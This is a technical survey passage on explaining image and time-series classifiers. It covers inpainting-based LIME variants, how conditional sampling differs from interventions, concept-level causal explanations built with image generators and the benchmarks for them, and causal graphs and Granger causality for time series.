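Inpainting uses a generative model to fill a hole in an image with content that is plausible given the surroundings. LIME-G, one of the methods in the bird study, replaces LIME's grey fill with an inpainter called DeepFill. LIME-G's copies no longer clustered in the puzzle classes, and their labels were spread almost evenly.

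*Inpainting Insights* (2026) updates this idea with a method called LILI, short for Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability. Its starting point is a photograph that ImageNet labels "band-aid", on which LIME fails to rank the band-aid first. The researchers tried eight fixed fills:

- the segment's own mean colour
- the mean colour of the whole image
- the mean colour of the neighbouring segments
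- black
- the median colour of the pixels along the image border
- the median colour of the segments along the image border
- the median of the neighbouring segments' mean colours
- the median of all the segments' mean colours

None of the eight put the band-aid first, but LILI did. The researchers attribute such failures to fills that resemble the original colour and to outlines that reveal what was there. This photograph shows that choosing a better colour will not always solve the problem, though a single example cannot show how common the problem is.

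LILI keeps LIME's segments, coin tosses, weights and regression, and changes only how it makes the copies:

1. Before sampling, it widens the mask of every segment by $m$ pixels on all sides.
2. For each copy, it combines the widened masks of all the segments that are off.
3. It passes the original photograph and the combined mask to LaMa, an inpainting network, which fills the whole masked area at once.
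4. It runs the black box on the result.

LaMa is fairly small, with 27 million parameters, and it can use information from the whole image when filling a hole. Diffusion models produce better pictures but take much longer, which matters because each explanation requires filling 1,000 copies of the image.

#### Why the masks had to be wider

Segment borders rarely follow an object exactly. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but left thin traces of them along its edge. LaMa painted the rose hips back in from these traces, so they were still visible when the segment was "off". With the mask 8 pixels wider, LaMa filled the area with background and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

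Widening also erases part of the neighbouring segments, which the surrogate still records as fully visible. Expanding a square segment with 40-pixel sides by 8 pixels on each side makes it 56 by 56, nearly doubling its area. Expanding it by 3 pixels increases the area by about a third.

#### How LILI performed

The researchers compared LILI with LIME and with their own version of LIME-G on ImageNet photographs. To measure realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the activations that real and altered images produce deep inside a classifier. It fits a multidimensional bell curve to each set of activations, with means $\mu$ and $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_g$, and computes

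$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

For a single activation, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower values mean the altered images are more like real ones.

The "crop score" in the table below measures explanation quality, and lower is better. It is computed by cropping the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring segments, enlarging the crop to full size and running the classifier on it. If the crop covers a share $a$ of the image and the classifier gives the original class a probability $p$, the score is $\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p$. For example, a crop that covers a fifth of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39. "Agreement" measures how similarly ten runs on the same photograph rank the top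 ten segments, where 1 means identical rankings. The ranges cover masks widened by 0 to 8 pixels.

| Method | FID | Average crop score | Agreement | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (mean colour) | 30.5 | −1.63 | .889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G (DeepFill) | 56.5 | −1.64 to −1.74 | .723 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| LILI (LaMa) | 6.7 | −1.69 to −1.82 | .852 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

LILI has by far the lowest FID. LIME-G has a worse FID than plain mean colours, so using a generative model does not guarantee realistic copies. DeepFill works best when most of the scene is visible. In the bird study, when it had to invent the background around a bird, it pasted in feathers and beaks. LIME's copies are half hidden, so filling them in is often a similar task. Qiu and colleagues had already warned that inpainted images can look plausible but fall outside the distribution of real images.

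FID also does not measure whether the objects are gone, only whether the copies are realistic. An inpainter that restored every hidden object perfectly would score close to zero, because its output would match the original photographs.

The improvement in explanation quality is modest. LILI's best average score is 0.19 lower than LIME's, equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same confidence, and scores vary much more than that between photographs. LILI's average was best with masks widened by 3 pixels and worst with 8 pixels, the width that removed the rose hips. This suggests that the damage to neighbouring segments soon outweighs the benefit of widening the masks.

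LILI is also slightly less stable than LIME. What LaMa paints into a segment depends on which other segments are off, so switching off the same segment can have different effects in different copies of the image. This can be useful when an object spans two segments and disappears only if both are off. The bird study found LIME-G more stable than LIME, but it used a grey fill for LIME, a different segmentation algorithm and another measure of stability, so the two results are hard to compare.

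### Inpainting is conditional sampling

LaMa's reconstruction of the rose hips was not a malfunction. An inpainter's task is to produce what probably belongs in the hole, and the traces at the edge made rose hips very probable. Winter, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectDrop*, describe inpainting as drawing the hidden pixels from their distribution given the visible ones. If $S$ is the hidden region, this is

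$$x_S \sim P(X_S \mid X_{\text{rest}} = x_{\text{rest}})$$

This is the conditional sampling rule from tables, applied to pixels instead of columns. A shadow, a reflection or a leftover edge is evidence of the hidden object, just as a high income was evidence of more schooling. But an intervention that removes a cause also removes its effects, so they can't be used to reconstruct it.

Suppose an object in region $S$ casts a shadow in region $R$, and the classifier outputs 1 if the image contains the object and 0 otherwise. Given the shadow, the inpainter redraws the object with probability 0.9.

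| Change | Region S | Region R | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | object | shadow | 1 |
| Inpaint S | object in 90% of fills | shadow | 0.9 |
| Take the object out of the room | bare floor | floor without shadow | 0 |

Removing the object lowers the output by 1, but inpainting $S$ lowers it by only 0.1 on average. An explanation based on the inpainting result would make the object seem nearly irrelevant, even though the classifier responds only to the object.

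The missing credit can also end up in the wrong place. Suppose that with both regions hidden, the inpainter draws an object in 20% of its fills. If all of LIME's copies have equal weight, a region's coefficient is the average output with it visible minus the average with it hidden:

- For the object region, this is $(1 + 1)/2 - (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45$.
- For the shadow region, it is $(1 + 0.9)/2 - (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35$.

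The shadow gets almost as much credit as the object, although the classifier does not use it and lighting up that patch of floor would not change the output. Janzing and colleagues raised the same objection to conditional sampling for tabular data.

A better inpainter would not solve this, because the more accurately it models real photographs, the more reliably it infers the object from the shadow. LaMa may make the problem more extreme. It computes a single fill for a given photograph and mask instead of sampling from a range of possibilities, so it would redraw the object either every time or never.

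The figure of 0.1 correctly measures how much region $S$ adds to what the rest of the photograph already implies about the output. This might be useful to someone deciding whether a camera needs to cover that part of the room. An auditor who asks whether the classifier uses the object needs the object's direct effect, which is 1. Covering $S$ with a grey patch would give that value, provided the patch itself did not disturb the classifier. Fixed fills therefore target the quantity the auditor needs but risk missingness bias, while inpainting reduces that risk but measures a different quantity.

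Neither a grey patch nor inpainting gives the object's total effect when the classifier also uses its shadow. Suppose the object contributes 0.7 to the output and the shadow 0.3. Taking the object out of the room removes both, so the output falls by 1. A neutral grey patch over $S$ leaves the shadow and lowers the output by 0.7. Inpainting $S$ lowers it by 0.07 on average. To reproduce the drop of 1, an edit must also remove the shadow, which lies outside the mask.

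### Removing the object and its effects

The mask can be enlarged to cover the shadow, but Winter and colleagues point out that a mask wide enough to cover everything the object affects also hides much of the scene, which the inpainter must then generate. In the tests of *No Shadow Left Behind* (2020), an inpainter also often painted new shadows into the hole even when the mask included the original one.

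Winter and colleagues instead collected examples of real interventions. Photographers took a picture with a camera on a tripod, removed one object and took a second picture, producing 2,500 pairs. A diffusion model trained on these pairs learned to remove objects together with their shadows and reflections, even objects the photographers could not have moved, such as buildings. Adding objects was harder and required more data, so the team ran the removal model on a large photo collection to create 350,000 artificial pairs. An explainer would need to both add and remove objects to set "dog" to present and absent.

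*GeoRemover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes an object in two steps. It first estimates a depth map, which records how far away each point is and contains no shadows, and removes the object from that map. A second model then renders a new photograph to match the edited depths. In one example, a method that edited only inside the mask left a child's shadow behind, and one that could edit elsewhere also erased the adult standing nearby. GeoRemover removed the child and the shadow and kept the adult. On one benchmark its FID was 29.9, against 99.9 for LaMa, the inpainter that LILI uses. The second model also learned from photographs taken with and without the object, so knowledge of how an object affects its surroundings again came from interventions.

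*BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) assembled 180 pairs of videos with and without an object, covering shadows and reflections as well as steam, ripples, dust trails, footprints and light from lamps. Current removal tools often filled the masked area convincingly but left these effects behind. Tools that differed greatly in whether they removed the shadow could score almost the same on standard measures of image similarity.

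Footprints also show that "without the object" is ambiguous. If a person walks out of the frame, the shadow goes and the footprints stay. If the person had never been there, both would be missing. Ekin and colleagues aim for the second outcome, but their formula renders the same scene state with and without the object. This works for a shadow, which exists only while the object blocks the light, but footprints are part of the scene's state, so removing them requires changing that state. An explanation that reports "the effect of the person" needs to specify whether it compares the image with one where the person has left or one where the person was never there.

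*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to test models that drive a car and state their reasons in words. If a model said it was slowing down for a pedestrian, the researchers removed the pedestrian from the camera images and ran the model again. They chose a removal tool that also erases shadows, reflections and glare. Five people rated how well three tools removed these effects, and the chosen tool averaged 4.67 out of 5, against 3.21 and 3.44 for the others. The researchers also discarded edits that left evidence of the removed object, such as the red glow of a car's tail lights.

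Even these edits remove only the object's effects on light. A pedestrian who steps into the road may also make the car ahead brake, and its brake lights would still be on after the edit. Manalu and colleagues also left the model's record of its own car's recent motion unchanged, so if that car had already begun to slow down for the pedestrian, the slowing was still in the model's input. Removing those effects requires knowing how people and vehicles influence one another, which no removal tool can learn from shadows and reflections alone.

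## Causal graphs over concepts in images

Knowledge about pedestrians and brake lights can be expressed in a causal graph if the variables are properties of the scene, such as "pedestrian in the road" and "car ahead braking". Researchers in explainable AI call such properties "concepts" when people can name them. Like detected objects, labelled concepts such as "grey hair" can serve as columns in a table of photographs. The main way around the pixel problem is to draw the causal arrows between concepts and use a generator, a model that produces images, to create an image that matches the concepts' values.

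### From an intervention to a score

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combine three components. A structural causal model covers the concepts $z$. A generator $\alpha$ turns the concepts, together with everything else about the picture $w$ (such as the background), into an image $x = \alpha(z, w)$. The black box $h$ then classifies the image. Their main example is a classifier that decides whether a face looks young or old. To find out whether it would still answer "young" if the person were old, the method does the following:

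1. It reads the concepts and $w$ from the photograph.
2. It uses the observed concepts to update the noise terms of the causal model, as in any counterfactual.
3. It sets do(Young = 0). The graph has arrows from age to grey hair and glasses, so these may change, but gender stays the same.
4. It generates an image for each possible combination of hair colour and glasses, keeping $w$ fixed.
5. It runs the classifier on each image.
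6. It adds up the probabilities of the combinations that change the classifier's answer.

The result is the probability of sufficiency, the chance that the intervention would have been enough to change the output to $y'$:

$$\text{PS} = \sum_{z^*} P(z^* \mid \text{observed concepts, intervention}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[h(\alpha(z^*, w)) = y']$$

Here $z^*$ runs over the possible concept values after the intervention, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

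One photograph shows a young woman with neither grey hair nor glasses. When the generator ages her face but adds neither, the classifier still labels her "young". With grey hair, glasses or both, it labels her "old". Her score is therefore the probability that she would have had at least one of the two if she had been old.

The causal model divides people by how their hair would respond to age. About 77% never go grey, 15% go grey only if they are old and male, and 7% go grey if they are old, whatever their gender. Two small groups make up the rest. For this woman, the model gives a 7.4% chance of grey hair in old age. Adding the chance of glasses brings the score to 0.121.

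Without arrows between the concepts, the score would be 0 because only her face would age. In the terms used for tables, her age has a total effect on the classifier's output but no direct effect. A plain intervention gives 0.137 because it resamples her hair and glasses without using the fact that she currently has neither.

A score of 0.121 could arise either because the classifier relies on hair and glasses for this woman or because the generator did not age her face enough, and we cannot tell which from the calculation.

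### Results on celebrity photographs

Bjøru and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They explained two classifiers, one for youth and one for attractiveness, both more than 80% accurate. For each, they chose the concepts that correlated most strongly with the target. Software detected dependences between these concepts, and a language model chose the direction of most arrows in the causal graph. The researchers did not always follow the data. For example, age and gender correlate in CelebA, but the researchers left out the arrow between them because they considered the correlation an accident of the collection.

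Across 2,000 test photographs, they calculated how often changing one concept would turn the answer "young" into "old":

| Intervention | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Make the person old | .972 |
| Add grey hair | .318 |
| Add glasses | .002 |
| Remove makeup | .000 |

Grey hair was sufficient for 58% of men but only 18% of women, a difference worth investigating before anyone uses the classifier. However, the generator drew grey hair relatively poorly, probably because few people in CelebA have it, and the researchers acknowledge this may have affected one of their examples.

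The causal graph contributed very little to the effect of age. Treating all the concepts as independent would have given .966 instead of .972, so nearly all the effect comes from how the generator ages a face. The graph made more difference for makeup. For young women without makeup who were classified as unattractive by the other classifier, adding makeup was sufficient to change the classification with probability .410, compared with .353 when the concepts were treated as independent. In the graph, makeup influences how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows appear, while the independent version leaves both unchanged.

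The team also compared their scores with TCAV, an older method that finds a concept's direction in the network's internal activations and counts how often a small step in that direction raises the output. For women whom the classifier rated unattractive, arched eyebrows scored .995 with TCAV but had a probability of sufficiency of .034. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts inflate the TCAV score. But the methods also measure different things, since a small step can raise the output almost every time without ever changing the label.

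### Earlier work

Bjøru and colleagues built on several earlier methods. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) put neural networks into a causal graph of concepts, where each network returned a distribution over a concept's values. They could therefore estimate the average effect of an intervention, but not an exact counterfactual for one photograph. They also discussed what a generator would need to connect the concepts to images.

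In the same year, Goyal, Feder and colleagues defined the causal concept effect in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect*:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid \mathrm{do}(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid \mathrm{do}(C = 0)]$$

Here $I$ is an image and $C$ is a concept. If the average output is 0.9 when a generator puts glasses on everyone and 0.6 when it puts them on no one, the effect of glasses is 0.3.

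Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) made counterfactuals for individual images practical with deep structural causal models, which use neural networks as the structural equations. For example, thicker strokes might make a handwritten digit brighter. One network recovers the noise term for that digit's brightness, and an encoder recovers details that are not in the graph, such as the shape of a loop. After an intervention on thickness, the model recalculates the brightness with the same noise, and a decoder draws the new digit with the same loop. An intervention on brightness does not change the thickness.

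### Can images alone reveal the concepts?

The generator learns what "young" means from CelebA's labels. Without labels, a generator has to learn its own latent variables, and many different sets of them can produce exactly the same images.

Suppose that the thickness $u$ and slant $v$ of handwritten digits are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. Define two new variables:

$$a = \frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

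These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator can draw every digit from either pair, $(a, b)$ or $(u, v)$, but interventions on the two pairs have different effects. A digit with $u = v = 1$ has $a = \sqrt{2}$ and $b = 0$. Setting $a$ to 0 makes both $u$ and $v$ 0, so the edit changes both the thickness and the slant.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this. For any two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many alternative sets of variables mix all of them and produce the same distribution of images. Collecting more photographs therefore cannot help, and a method can succeed only if it makes further assumptions or uses another kind of data. They also trained over 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good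 ones without labels.

Several kinds of extra data can help, and the digits illustrate how:

- **Labels.** If people measure the thickness of some digits, $u$ will match their measurements and $a$ will not.
- **Interventions.** If the writers switch to a broader pen and change nothing else, the distribution of $u$ shifts and that of $v$ does not. Described in terms of $a$ and $b$, both variables shift, so the single change shows that $u$ and $v$ are the better description.
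- **Several environments.** Suppose thickness varies more in a second school, with a variance of 4 instead of 1, while slant varies as before. There, $a$ and $b$ have a covariance of $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$. Only $u$ and $v$ are independent in both schools.

Real images mix their latent variables in more complicated ways, so more interventions or environments are usually needed, along with assumptions about how the mixing works. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) lists the necessary data as labelled datasets from several domains or paired examples, and describes these as expensive or generally unavailable. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a model to predict missing labels from the image, so people have to label only some of the images.

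### Labels do not settle counterfactuals

Even when every concept is labelled and the graph is correct, data may not determine what a particular image would have looked like. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of brain volume, which influences the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain.

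Suppose a patient's ventricles are 5 ml larger than average for her brain volume. If her brain had been smaller, one equation might put her ventricles 5 ml above the new average, while another might put them 5 ml below it. If the noise is symmetric, both equations can fit the same population data perfectly. Assuming that a higher noise value means larger ventricles at every brain volume rules out the second equation. The analyst also has to assume that the graph is correct and that there are no hidden common causes.

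This assumption is hard to apply to the image itself. The noise of a brain scan includes the folds of the cortex, the scanner's settings and thousands of other details, and there is no obvious way to say that one combination of these is "more" than another. According to Vishnubhatla and colleagues, a mathematical counterpart to the assumption exists, but developers have to impose it while training the generator and cannot add it afterwards.

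When the data are consistent with several scores, the analyst can report a range. For the young woman above, Bjøru and colleagues found that every causal model consistent with their graph and data gives a score between .121 and .138. They warn that the range can run from 0 to 1 when the observed case is rare, so two models that fit the same data equally well could give opposite explanations.

### How good are the generators?

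Nobody can photograph the same person at the same moment in a world where they are older, so benchmarks rely on indirect checks. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, use four:

- *Effectiveness* measures whether a separate classifier finds the intended value of the concept in the new image.
- *Composition* measures how well the generator reproduces the original when nothing is supposed to change.
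- *Realism* measures how closely the generated images resemble real ones, using FID.
- *Minimality* measures whether the edit changed more than it had to.

They compared three types of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. A hierarchical VAE (HVAE) does this at several levels of detail. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The HVAE did best on most measures, but its images reflected the requested attributes only after extra training against classifiers, and it failed on larger images of 256 × 256 pixels.

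*Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds a causal model of the attributes to Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image generator, and uses the same benchmark. The table below gives the results on CelebA with a graph over age, gender, beard and baldness. The first four columns show effectiveness as an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is best. The fifth shows composition as LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity, where 0 means identical.

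| Generator | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness | LPIPS with no change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | .350 | .909 | .296 | .412 | .282 | 59.4 |
| HVAE | .654 | .949 | .441 | .611 | .122 | 35.7 |
| GAN | .413 | .982 | .233 | .492 | .276 | 27.9 |
| Causal-Adapter | .585 | .999 | .521 | .588 | .017 | 8.2 |

Causal-Adapter's images are much more realistic and closer to the originals, but it is no better than the older HVAE at changing age or baldness.

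The same paper tests whether the causal graph matters, using artificial pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. After an intervention on the light, the average error in the shadow's length was .235 without a graph, .104 with a wrong graph and .051 with the correct one. Without a graph, moving the light also tended to move the pendulum, because the two were correlated in the training data. This is more direct evidence that the graph's arrows matter than any of CALIME's tests on tables, though it comes from a scene with known physics.

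In November 2026, Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared two ways of editing photographs with the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3. Inversion runs the generator backwards to turn the photograph into noise, then forwards again with the new attributes. FlowEdit edits the photograph directly, without turning it into noise, by following the difference between the generator's predictions for the old and new attributes. Their scores are not comparable with the table above because they used a different set-up.

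| Method | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness | LPIPS from original, age edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | .246 | .742 | .476 | .122 | .026 |
| Causal-Adapter | .530 | .997 | .424 | .497 | .166 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, inversion | .856 | .937 | .522 | .405 | .369 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FlowEdit | .866 | .927 | .215 | .039 | .078 |

FlowEdit is as effective as inversion at changing age and stays much closer to the original image, but it almost never makes anyone bald. The HVAE's small distance from the original is misleading because its age edits mostly failed.

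The trade-off was similar for brain scans. When the researchers requested ventricles enlarged to a size that only 5% of people exceed, inversion produced 82% of the requested change and the direct method 47%. When they then requested the original size, the direct method nearly recovered the original scan, with an LPIPS distance of .047, compared with .435 for inversion. Inversion also produced unstable images in 15 of 273 cases, and the direct method in none.

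### When the generator causes the explanation

Let $x$ be the original image, $\hat{x}$ the generated one, and $x^*$ the image that the intervention would really have produced. The measured change in the classifier's output is then

$$h(\hat{x}) - h(x) = \left[h(x^*) - h(x)\right] + \left[h(\hat{x}) - h(x^*)\right]$$

The first bracket is the concept's effect and the second is the generator's error. Since nobody has $x^*$, nobody can measure the two separately.

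The error can take many forms. In Vishnubhatla and colleagues' tests, the HVAE changed the overall contrast of some faces instead of the requested attribute, yet it had the best realism score of all the methods for age and gender. If the requested attribute is age and the classifier responds to contrast, the explanation would wrongly attribute that response to age. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), an older generator meant to add a smile produced glowing teeth. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) found that one GAN enlarged the ventricles when it repeatedly redrew a scan. Ventricles also enlarge as brain tissue is lost, so a dementia classifier might respond to this error as it would to disease.

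Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, measured such side effects. They added or removed an effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, then used separate models to predict the effusion and the patient's sex and age from the edited images. RadCF is their generator. The age error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Effusion as requested | Sex unchanged | Age error |
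|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | .991 | .771 | .147 |
| Diffusion model | .338 | .977 | .056 |
| Image-space flow | .497 | .977 | .058 |
| RadCF | .659 | .968 | .058 |

The HVAE almost always makes the requested change, but in 23% of its images the model used for checking no longer identifies the patient's sex correctly. A classifier that looks only at sex and agrees with the checking model would change its output in about a fifth of these images, and the explanation would attribute the change to the effusion. The other generators mostly preserve sex and age but often fail to change the effusion, so a classifier that relies on effusions would appear to ignore them.

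Bjøru and colleagues describe a similar risk in their experiment. Their generator represents age only as "young" or "old", so it tends to make everyone look typical of one group. Suppose a man of 50 is labelled "young" but the classifier predicts "old". If the researchers ask the generator only to add glasses, it may also make him look younger. The classifier's prediction then changes to "young", and the change is wrongly attributed to the glasses. The researchers assumed that this effect was negligible in their examples.

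A simple precaution would be to compare the edited image with a version the generator has redrawn without changing any concepts, rather than with the original photograph. If the classifier already labels the redrawn man as young, the glasses cannot be the cause of that label. This comparison removes errors that occur in both versions, but not errors that appear only in the edited image, such as glowing teeth.

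Checking the other concepts, as Xing and colleagues did, catches more. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* likewise requires separate checks that the target changed, that its effects responded and that everything else stayed the same. But these checks cover only the listed concepts. Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove that no measure based on the requested attributes can distinguish two generators that deliver those attributes exactly. A black box takes the whole image as input, so it could still respond differently to the two generators' images. Vishnubhatla and colleagues also found that one of their models returned similar faces for many different people, which neither effectiveness nor distance from the original revealed.

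*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* concludes that auditors should avoid generators, because using them means explaining one black box with another. In its tests on brain scans and skin lesions, a GAN's counterfactuals were far more similar to one another than the original images were. Its alternative starts with a healthy scan, finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased, and takes the pixel values that were sufficient for that label. It then gradually shifts a small patch of the healthy scan towards those values. This changed the label for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS of .25. However, the edit does not correspond to any named change in the patient, so it cannot be used to answer questions about disease or ageing.

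Even an imperfect generator can be useful for comparing classifiers, so rejecting generators altogether seems too strict. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect effusions, with an increasingly strong false link between effusions and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Changing only the direction altered 11% of predictions by the classifier without the false link and 47% by the one with the strongest. Ordinary accuracy measures did not reveal the problem. The 11% could be partly due to generator error, but an error common to all ten comparisons would not explain the increase.

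### Concepts or regions?

Concept scores can provide information that region scores cannot. Bjøru and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to highlight influential regions, on two of their young faces. It highlighted the chin of one and the area around the eyes of the other, but did not show what about those features mattered. A concept, such as a sepia tint, can also describe the whole picture, and its score can be averaged over many photographs because the concept means the same thing in each.

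Concepts also make total effects possible. In an example from Xing and colleagues, a patient with a severe effusion is more likely to be X-rayed lying down, which changes the direction of the view. If the graph has an arrow from effusion to view, intervening on the effusion can also change the view. If the classifier relies on the view as a shortcut, the total effect includes that shortcut, while an edit that keeps the view fixed leaves it out. Bjøru and colleagues consider total effects more dependable because they don't change with the level of detail in the graph. For example, adding "wrinkles" as a concept between age and the image shrinks the direct effect of age but leaves its total effect the same.

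As with object detectors, the main drawback is that the method can only find concepts on its list. ReX searched the pixels, so it could report the tennis player's shorts without anyone having listed them beforehand. Bjøru and colleagues therefore warn against choosing concepts according to what a classifier ought to use. Their own rule picks the concepts most correlated with the target, so it could still miss a feature that the classifier uses despite a weaker correlation.

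An explanation can also attribute a missing concept's effect to a listed concept. Suppose older people in a collection usually wear dark clothes, and the list of concepts includes age but not clothing. The generator may learn to darken the clothes whenever it ages someone. If the classifier relies on dark clothes, the explanation will then attribute its predictions to age. Training the classifier and the generator on the same photographs makes this more likely, because both can learn the same accidental link.

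## Variables and causal graphs for time series

Time series have two advantages over photographs. Many come with named channels, such as heart rate and blood pressure, so nobody has to label concepts first. Their readings are also ordered in time, and a cause cannot come after its effect, so an arrow between readings from different times can only point forward. In a table, experts or tests on the noise have to determine the direction.

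The time order of two readings does not establish whether there is an arrow between them. Suppose a storm raises one river after an hour and another, in the next valley, after three hours. The first river then predicts the second two hours ahead, but damming the first would leave the second unchanged. The storm is a hidden common cause, and because it affects the rivers at different times, the data look as if there were a delayed arrow from the first to the second. Time order also can't determine the direction of an arrow between two readings from the same moment.

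### Which parts of a series could be columns?

Whether a time series has variables that mean the same thing in every example depends partly on whether the data are one long record or many short curves.

A forecasting model often learns from one long record, such as five years of daily temperature and electricity demand. An analyst can slide a window along the record and turn each position into a row, with columns such as "temperature today" and "temperature yesterday". Each column means the same thing in every row, so a single record yields a table with many rows.

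A classifier usually receives many short curves instead. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) lists common benchmark datasets that include heart signals, readings from a car sensor and spoken digits. Each curve can be a row, but the 60th reading may fall on a peak in one curve and on a flat stretch in the next, much as the same pixel position showed an ear in one photograph and sky in another. Aligning the curves helps. For example, if heart signals all start at the same point in a heartbeat, the 60th reading comes at roughly the same phase in each, although a faster heart will be further along by then.

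| Candidate variable | Same meaning in every example? | Does it have a place in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole channel | Yes | No, it covers the whole record |
| One channel, a fixed number of steps back | Yes, in a long record | Yes |
| One channel at a fixed position in a short curve | Only if the curves are aligned | Yes |
| Segment | Only if its borders and the alignment match | Yes, roughly |
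| Shape, such as a peak | Yes, once someone has defined it | Yes, where it occurs |
| Strength of a frequency | Yes, at the same length and sampling rate | No, it covers the whole window |

Explainers already group readings in some of these ways. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) describes Vector SHAP, which gives one score to a channel's entire recent history, and WindowSHAP, which gives one score to each stretch of time. An economist may well prefer a single score for "interest rates" to separate scores for the rate one, two and three months ago. Grouping also reduces computation, but it does not determine the arrows in the causal graph.

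Shapes are closer to the concepts used for images. A program can search every curve for a certain kind of peak and record whether it occurs, when, and how high it is. As with a list of concepts, the resulting table leaves out any shape that nobody defined.

Frequencies are harder to use as variables. The strength of a ten-per-second rhythm is comparable across curves, but a program computes it from all the readings in the window. An arrow between that strength and one of the readings would therefore represent a calculation rather than a causal effect, as does the link between entropy and variance in the banknote data.

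### Lagged and same-moment arrows

One channel at one moment is the variable that makes most use of time. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, writes a structural causal model for such variables as

$$x_{j,t} = f_j\big(\mathrm{pa}(j,t),\; \nu_{j,t}\big)$$

Here $x_{j,t}$ is the reading of channel $j$ at time $t$, $\nu_{j,t}$ is its noise, and $\mathrm{pa}(j,t)$ stands for the direct causes of $x_{j,t}$. These can be earlier readings of any channel, including $j$, or readings of other channels at time $t$.

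Take a heater and the temperature of a room, recorded every ten minutes as differences from their averages. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that

$$H_t = 0.3\,H_{t-1} - 0.5\,T_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad T_t = 0.8\,T_{t-1} + 0.6\,H_t + \text{noise}$$

A low room temperature causes the heater to turn up, and the heater warms the room within the same ten minutes. If each channel is a single node, the graph has arrows in both directions between heater and temperature. These arrows form a loop, which CALIME does not allow.

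Giving each moment its own node removes the loop. The arrows between the two channels then run

$$T_1 \to H_2 \to T_2 \to H_3 \to T_3 \to \dots$$

with further arrows from each channel to its own next reading. No path ever returns to where it started. This works as long as at least one step of the loop takes longer than the sampling interval. If the thermostat responded within seconds, both arrows would connect readings from the same moment and the loop would remain.

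In *One Thing Leads to Another*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) call a graph with one node per channel a summary graph, and a graph with a node for each channel at every moment a full graph. A window graph shows only enough consecutive moments to include every delay between cause and effect. It describes the whole record if the same arrows and equations apply at all times, a condition called causal stationarity. The readings may still drift under this condition. In a random walk, for example, each value is the previous one plus noise, so the equation stays the same although the values spread further over time.

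A table may hide such dynamics. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) shows that an ordinary structural causal model can describe the state a process settles into and how that state shifts after an intervention. A column for average room temperature could have a sensible arrow in such a model, but the arrow would not show how long the effect takes.

### Granger causality

The oldest test for arrows between series is Granger causality, which Clive Granger proposed in 1969. Channel $X$ "Granger-causes" channel $Y$ if the past of $X$ improves predictions of $Y$ beyond what the past of $Y$ already allows. In the linear version, an analyst chooses a number of past steps $Q$ and fits two regressions, each giving a prediction $\hat{Y}_t$:

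$$\hat{Y}_t = a_1 Y_{t-1} + \dots + a_Q Y_{t-Q}$$

$$\hat{Y}_t = c_1 Y_{t-1} + \dots + c_Q Y_{t-Q} + b_1 X_{t-1} + \dots + b_Q X_{t-Q}$$

If the second regression predicts better by more than chance would explain, the test yields an arrow from $X$ to $Y$. The improvement should also persist when both regressions include the past values of every other recorded channel. Otherwise, $X$ may improve the prediction only because it carries information from one of those channels.

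In the room example, substituting the heater's equation into the temperature's gives $T_t = 0.5\,T_{t-1} + 0.18\,H_{t-1} + \text{noise}$. The test would correctly detect that the heater influences the temperature, but it would place the effect ten minutes too late because it uses only past readings.

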